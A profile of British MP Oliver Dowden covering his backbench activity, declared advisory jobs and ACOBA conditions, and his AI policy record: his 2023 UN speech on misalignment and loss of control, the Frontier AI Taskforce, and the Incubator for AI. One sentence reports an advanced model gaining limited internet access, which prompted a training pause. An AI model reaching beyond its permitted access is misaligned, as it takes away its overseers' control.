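Kemi Badenoch won the leadership on 2 November 2024, and Dowden left the front bench three days later. He has not returned to it; the Conservative Party's *Conservatives announce new Shadow Cabinet* (2026), published on 7 September, does not include him, and neither does ConservativeHome's full list of junior spokesmen and whips. Badenoch did give front-bench posts to other ministers from Sunak's government, such as Tom Tugendhat and Damian Hinds. Alex Burghart, who succeeded Dowden as shadow Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster in 2024, is now deputy leader of the party.

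As a backbencher, Dowden has been moderately active. By April 2026 he had made 63 speeches in 44 debates and asked 257 written questions, according to Beyond the Vote's *Hertsmere / data*, and he spoke most often about the economy. He had taken part in 62 per cent of votes and sat on no committees. The figures appear to start with the 2024 election. MPs from opposing parties often agree to miss votes together, so a missed vote does not always mean inactivity.

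Most of his other subjects are typical of a suburban constituency MP. Parallel Parliament's *Oliver Dowden Alert Sample* shows him questioning housing and health ministers in July 2025. That month he asked the Foreign Office about the neutrality of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, whose critics accuse it of links to Hamas. He has long been close to Jewish and pro-Israel groups. In August 2026 Dowden visited a new pub in Elstree and discussed the cost of National Insurance, the payroll tax that Labour had raised for employers.

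In May 2025 he became chair of Conservative Friends of India and of the all-party parliamentary group on the UAE, an informal group of MPs and peers interested in the country. By February 2026 his register entry no longer listed the UAE role. UK Parliament lists three visits to Abu Dhabi between October 2025 and January 2026, worth £41,745 in total. The UAE embassy paid for two. BRIDGE, an Abu Dhabi organisation whose summit he addressed, paid for the other, which included Formula 1 hospitality.

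### Paid advisory work

MPs may take outside jobs if they declare them, but they may not lobby for pay. Dowden first took outside work during Truss's premiership. Parallel Parliament's *Oliver Dowden Financial Disclosures* records £8,398 from the hedge fund Caxton Associates for 12 hours' work over a month, and £5,000 a month from Heni, an art services company. He gave up both jobs when he rejoined the cabinet. The Guardian pointed out that Caxton's chief executive had hosted a reception for Kwasi Kwarteng, Truss's Chancellor, on the evening of the mini-budget. Dowden, who had backed Truss's opponent for the party leadership, had no part in that budget.

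He returned to both firms after the 2024 defeat and later took a post with Francisco Partners, an American technology investor. The table lists each post's start date in the register and the payments that appear to be for it.

| Firm | Start of post | Official advice | Apparent payments to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caxton Associates | 2 November 2024 | August 2024 | £105,000 |
| Heni | 2 November 2024 | November 2024 | £170,000 |
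| Francisco Partners | 16 June 2025 | June 2025 | £72,500 |

The total of £347,500 is more certain than its division between firms. TheyWorkForYou's *Changes to the Register of Members' Interests* links the first payment in each job to a firm but mostly omits the payer after that, so the rest of the division is based on matching amounts and hours. It is least certain for two payments in March 2026, together worth £27,500, which Consolidate's *Sir Oliver Dowden* lists without hours. The total excludes £9,018 for travel to a conference.

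Former ministers had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) before taking jobs within two years of leaving office. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* on Caxton required Dowden to wait three months, the standard period for cabinet ministers. He started on the day Badenoch won, while he still formally held his shadow posts. The committee saw little risk that the job would look like a reward for favours, because he had made no decisions about the firm. It was more worried about Caxton's unknown clients, and for two years it barred him from lobbying the government for Caxton or advising the firm on policies he had helped to make.

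The conditions for Heni were lighter. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* on that job again barred lobbying and advice on government contracts, but omitted the ban on advising about his own policies. The Francisco Partners job raised another issue because Dowden would be helping the firm choose investments. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* on that role also barred him from winning business for the firm by lobbying contacts he had made in other governments and organisations while in office. As Deputy Prime Minister, he had held two meetings with the private equity industry, but he told the committee that Francisco Partners was not present and that no policy had resulted.

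These checks were fairly thin. The committee relied on Dowden's description of each job and on the Cabinet Office, which confirmed his account of his dealings. The Caxton letter includes a warning that the advice does not endorse "the newsletter", evidently left over from someone else's case. ACOBA had no power to punish anyone who ignored its advice, and it closed on 12 October 2025, as the Civil Service Commission's *Petitgas, Franck* notes. The two-year limits on Dowden ended in July 2026, but the ban on using privileged information has no end date.

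Steve Bowbrick, who writes about Radlett, is Dowden's most persistent local critic. Bowbrick (2026), in *The Sir Oliver Dowden sketchy behaviour monitor, part three*, accepts that the jobs are within the rules and that Dowden declares everything, but says he spends half his time working for financial companies. The declared hours are lower, at between 35 and 40 a month from November 2024 to January 2026, or about one working week in four. That is still a lot for a full-time MP. The work pays £500 an hour or more.

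The Caxton post may have continued beyond its original term. UK Parliament (2024) gives an end date of 1 November 2026 but also marks the agreement as running "until further notice".

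## Artificial intelligence: his warnings and his plans for government

Before he became Deputy Prime Minister, Dowden had dealt with artificial intelligence (AI) only briefly, through the 2018 cross-government review and the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan that his culture department prepared.

By 2023 ChatGPT had brought AI to the attention of prime ministers, and Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world in making it safe. Dowden warned other governments about AI even as he pressed his own to use much more of it.

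### A "total revolution"

In August 2023 Dowden told The Times that AI would bring "a total revolution", faster and more extensive than the industrial revolution, as STV News reported in *AI 'will have a more significant impact than industrial revolution'*. He expected AI to take over "the boring bits of jobs" and said the government would have to help people move into new work. He also thought that it threatened democracies, and that terrorists could use it to learn about dangerous materials and hackers as a short cut. He added that ministers should go by the evidence and be careful not to overstate these dangers.

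Dowden's example was the hacking of the Electoral Commission's voter records, which the commission had just disclosed. He called it "precisely" the kind of threat ministers had been warning about, but nobody has shown that the hackers used AI.

Dowden's general warning has held up better. In November 2026 a cyber attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Andy Burnham, now the Labour Prime Minister, said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. He also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

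### The speech to the United Nations

Dowden set out his views most fully in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*, which he gave in New York on 22 September 2023. Most of the speech was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

Dowden started from how little anyone understood AI. He said many people argued that it was unlike any other technology because its creators did not know how it worked and could neither explain nor predict what it did. That was broadly right, because engineers design the process that trains a model, but the result is a vast collection of numbers, and they cannot simply read the model's future behaviour from them.

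Dowden expected the main risks to come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". He did not define the terms. Misuse is deliberate harm, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyber attack. Misadventure is accidental harm, for example when a system fails or people trust it with a task it does badly. Misalignment means a system pursues something other than what people want, and they may be unable to stop it if it is capable enough. One of the dangers Dowden wanted governments to discuss was "losing control of the machines themselves".

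He then ruled out stopping AI development, which he said some experts had called for earlier in the year. He was presumably referring to the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. "I do not believe we can hold back the tide," Dowden said. Companies and countries were already racing each other, and the companies' stated aim was superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every way.

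He therefore concluded that governments had to develop rules alongside the technology, rather than afterwards as they had with earlier inventions, and that they were falling behind. He argued that companies "must not mark their own homework" and that only nation states could reassure the public about the gravest risks to national security.

Britain's answer was the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team set up that year to test advanced models for dangers. Dowden said it had brought the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano together with the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. He called it the first body in the world to develop the capacity for safe external "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. He hoped it would become permanent and offer its services to other countries.

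Dowden answered those who thought this was science fiction by quoting a May 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI developers and academics put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He said governments that ignored "this expert consensus" would endanger their citizens. "Consensus" was too strong a word, because although the heads of several leading AI companies had signed, some prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun of Meta, thought such fears far-fetched. But a government can reasonably take precautions without a consensus, and Dowden was careful to say that he was no expert himself.

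### Could anyone slow it down?

Dowden's refusal to consider a pause fits poorly with the extinction warning, although the two positions do not contradict each other, since a danger can be both grave and unavoidable. His remarks about the "tide" conflated the fairly safe claim that nobody could stop AI from developing with the much less obvious claim that nobody could delay or limit its most dangerous forms. His only argument for the second claim was that a race had begun.

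Governments also raced to build nuclear weapons, yet they negotiated limits on tests and stockpiles. Dowden said that the most important action on AI would be international, but he dismissed in advance a pause, one of the main measures countries might agree on. He could have replied that Britain had no power over American or Chinese laboratories, and that a pause nobody could verify would penalise whoever kept to it. That is a good argument against pausing alone, but a weaker one against trying to negotiate a pause that others could verify.

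Events in 2026 fit his prediction better than his reasoning. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited internet access. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Developers can therefore stop when they choose to, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

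Events have also supported his optimism. Dowden told the General Assembly that if the Millennium Prize Problems were solvable at all, frontier AI would help to answer at least some such questions within his listeners' lifetimes. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. An AI-assisted proof settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

### Who marks the homework?

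Dowden's demand for outside checks went further than his own government's policy. A white paper in March 2023 had left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. Peltz (2023), in *Britain uses UN speech to show that it wants to be a leader*, contrasted his pitch with the European Union's binding rules, though the EU did not finally adopt them until 2024. In the speech, Dowden applauded companies' voluntary commitments. The Taskforce had no legal right to see a model, so it could check one only if the company agreed to provide access.

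The summit he had advertised took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Leading companies agreed there to let governments test new models before release. This was progress on outside testing, but the agreement was voluntary.

That month the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the Labour government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. This gave Dowden the permanent body he had wanted. Burnham has called it "a global asset" and credited Sunak with creating it. The institute's findings also support the first step in Dowden's argument. In November 2026 it wrote to Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (Self, 2026, *Burnham*).

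Parliament has still not given the institute the power to demand access to models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that the institute would see a model before release or hear about incidents, and did not settle what should happen if officials and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

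In 2024 Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but its ministers have since moved towards the position of Dowden's government. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to test models independently before release. His main reason was that companies might respond by withholding their best models from Britain (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, says Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in the country.

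Reynolds may be right about the risk, but a company that can end the inspections by keeping its models out of Britain has considerable influence over how it is inspected. Burnham hopes to get round this problem through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) includes independent checks on developers among the four principles he wants other countries to accept. Dowden had asked the UN for much the same thing three years earlier.

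### The Incubator for AI

Dowden had more direct power over how the British state used AI. In November 2023 he announced the Incubator for AI (i.AI), what he called a "crack squad" of engineers and data scientists in the Cabinet Office who would build tools for public services.

On 29 February 2024 he set out his plans at Imperial College London in *Deputy Prime Minister speech on AI for Public Good*. The Incubator's 30 staff had started ten pilots within a few months, and he would expand the team to 70. One pilot looked for the fraud and error in pharmacies that he said cost taxpayers £1 billion a year. Another was meant to move asylum seekers out of hotels more efficiently. A third would read and summarise public responses to government consultations, saving up to £80 million a year.

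The plans came with £110 million, which Ford described in *Deputy Prime Minister sets out government plans for AI at Imperial* as money for rolling out AI in public services, so the Incubator was probably not the only recipient.

Dowden also tried to stop departments from buying separate systems that could not work together. He agreed with the Treasury that a department would get money for an AI project only if it cooperated with the Incubator. This measure was less eye-catching than the pilots but potentially more important, because it gave a small team some influence over much larger budgets. He credited Alex Burghart, his junior minister, with doing most of the work.

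Dowden was far less guarded about AI in government than he had been at the UN. He called AI a potential "silver bullet", insisting he did not use the phrase lightly, and said adopting it rapidly was the route to a smaller state. At a briefing before the speech, he told journalists that it was "the only way, I think", to reduce civil service numbers sustainably, according to Markson (2024), in *Dowden*. The government wanted to cut 66,000 posts by the end of the next spending review. Dowden reasoned that departments had grown to cope with Brexit and the pandemic, and could not keep numbers down unless the administrative work needed fewer people.

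PCS, the largest civil service union, objected the same day. Its general secretary, Fran Heathcote, accepted that AI was coming but opposed "mass job losses", and wanted staff to share the gains through shorter hours and higher pay. She also argued that cuts on that scale would mean using software to decide claims and cases in areas such as benefits, tax and justice. The union planned to seek an agreement banning systems that removed people from such decisions.

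In the speech, Dowden clearly distinguished AI "suggestions and support" from decisions, which people would still make, and he had told The Times that ministers would never hand their own decisions to AI. But Heathcote had found a weakness in the plan. If officials still have to make every decision, AI can save only the time they spend preparing, and they also need time to check its output.

### What one tool could save

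The consultation tool was later named Consult. In May 2025 the UK government's *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* reported a trial on responses to a Scottish Government consultation, in which Consult and human experts ranked the main themes nearly identically. The government hoped that wider use would save officials 75,000 days of analysis a year.

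An official works about 225 days a year, so 75,000 days is the work of about 333 people. It would take almost 200 tools with the same effect to match the 66,000 posts that Dowden's government wanted to cut.

Even 333 is an upper limit, because the estimate assumes that nobody would need to check the results: 75,000 days is the total time spent on analysing around 500 consultations a year, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test*. The article puts the possible saving in staff costs at £20 million a year, a quarter of Dowden's upper figure, though he may also have been counting fees to outside contractors.

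Consultations are a small part of the civil service's work, and a tool that sped up benefit claims or tax cases could save far more. Mistakes in those areas also do the most harm to the person concerned, and it was there that the union most wanted people to stay in charge.

### What became of the Incubator

The plan to cut 66,000 civil service posts did not continue under Labour. The civil service grew from about 543,000 people in March 2024 to about 550,000 a year later, according to its annual statistics. This growth is weak evidence about whether Dowden was right, because most of the tools were still on trial and Labour had other staffing priorities.

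Labour kept the Incubator but moved it from the Cabinet Office to the technology department in July 2024. In January 2025 ministers merged it into the Government Digital Service, which runs the government's main website. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's *About us* page still listed about 60 staff in July 2026, which suggests it never quite reached the size Dowden had promised.

Several of its tools became part of Humphrey, a collection named after an official in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. Ministers had closed most of them by May 2026, as Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reported.

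| Tool | Purpose | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Redbox | Summarising documents and preparing briefings | Closed |
| Parlex | Searching parliamentary debates | Closed |
| Caddy | Helping Citizens Advice staff answer questions | Closed |
| Medguard | Supporting pharmacists | Closed |
| Consult | Analysing consultation responses | Continuing |
| Extract | Digitising old planning documents | Continuing |

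Redbox, named after the cases in which ministers carry their papers, was the best known. The Incubator retired its code in December 2025. By then, according to Dennen and Chernbumroong's *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (2026), the trade department had developed its own version, which survives as DBT Assist. The paper describes a move from a general chatbot towards tools for particular tasks, such as checking officials' advice to ministers.

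Ian Murray, the minister responsible, said the closed pilots had shown AI could make offices more efficient, but newer, widely available products had overtaken several of them. He wanted the engineers to work on problems such as social housing and the department to concentrate on replacing outdated computer systems. Dowden had said in 2024 that nothing would match the private sector's innovation, so it should not have surprised him that commercial products beat a general assistant built by a small public team. Consult and Extract do narrower jobs for which the government is the obvious customer.

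Burnham broke up the technology department in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the Government Digital Service to Dowden's old culture department and gave the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI across the public sector and for the AI Security Institute. The announcement put the Cabinet Office back in charge of the work Dowden had started there, though it did not name the Incubator.

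### Since leaving office

Dowden appears to have said little publicly about AI since July 2024, although one of his outside jobs is with a technology investor. His clearest contribution was a question in the Commons on 20 May 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). Frontier models had become much better at finding weaknesses in software, and he asked what contact ministers had with the companies that make them, "particularly Anthropic". He also asked whether ministers would change the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with the problem.

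Kanishka Narayan, the junior technology minister, answered that the AI Security Institute had worked with Anthropic before the company deployed its Mythos model. On the bill, he said only that ministers would keep the matter under review. Six months later, after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the government promised an amendment committing it to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

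Dowden was not among the supporters listed in May 2026 on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI campaigns to prevent superintelligence, and its statement opens with the same extinction warning that Dowden quoted at the UN. Other Conservatives had signed, including John Whittingdale, a minister under Dowden at the culture department, and Viscount Camrose, AI minister in Sunak's government. Many MPs never sign campaign statements, so this does not show that Dowden opposes such a law.
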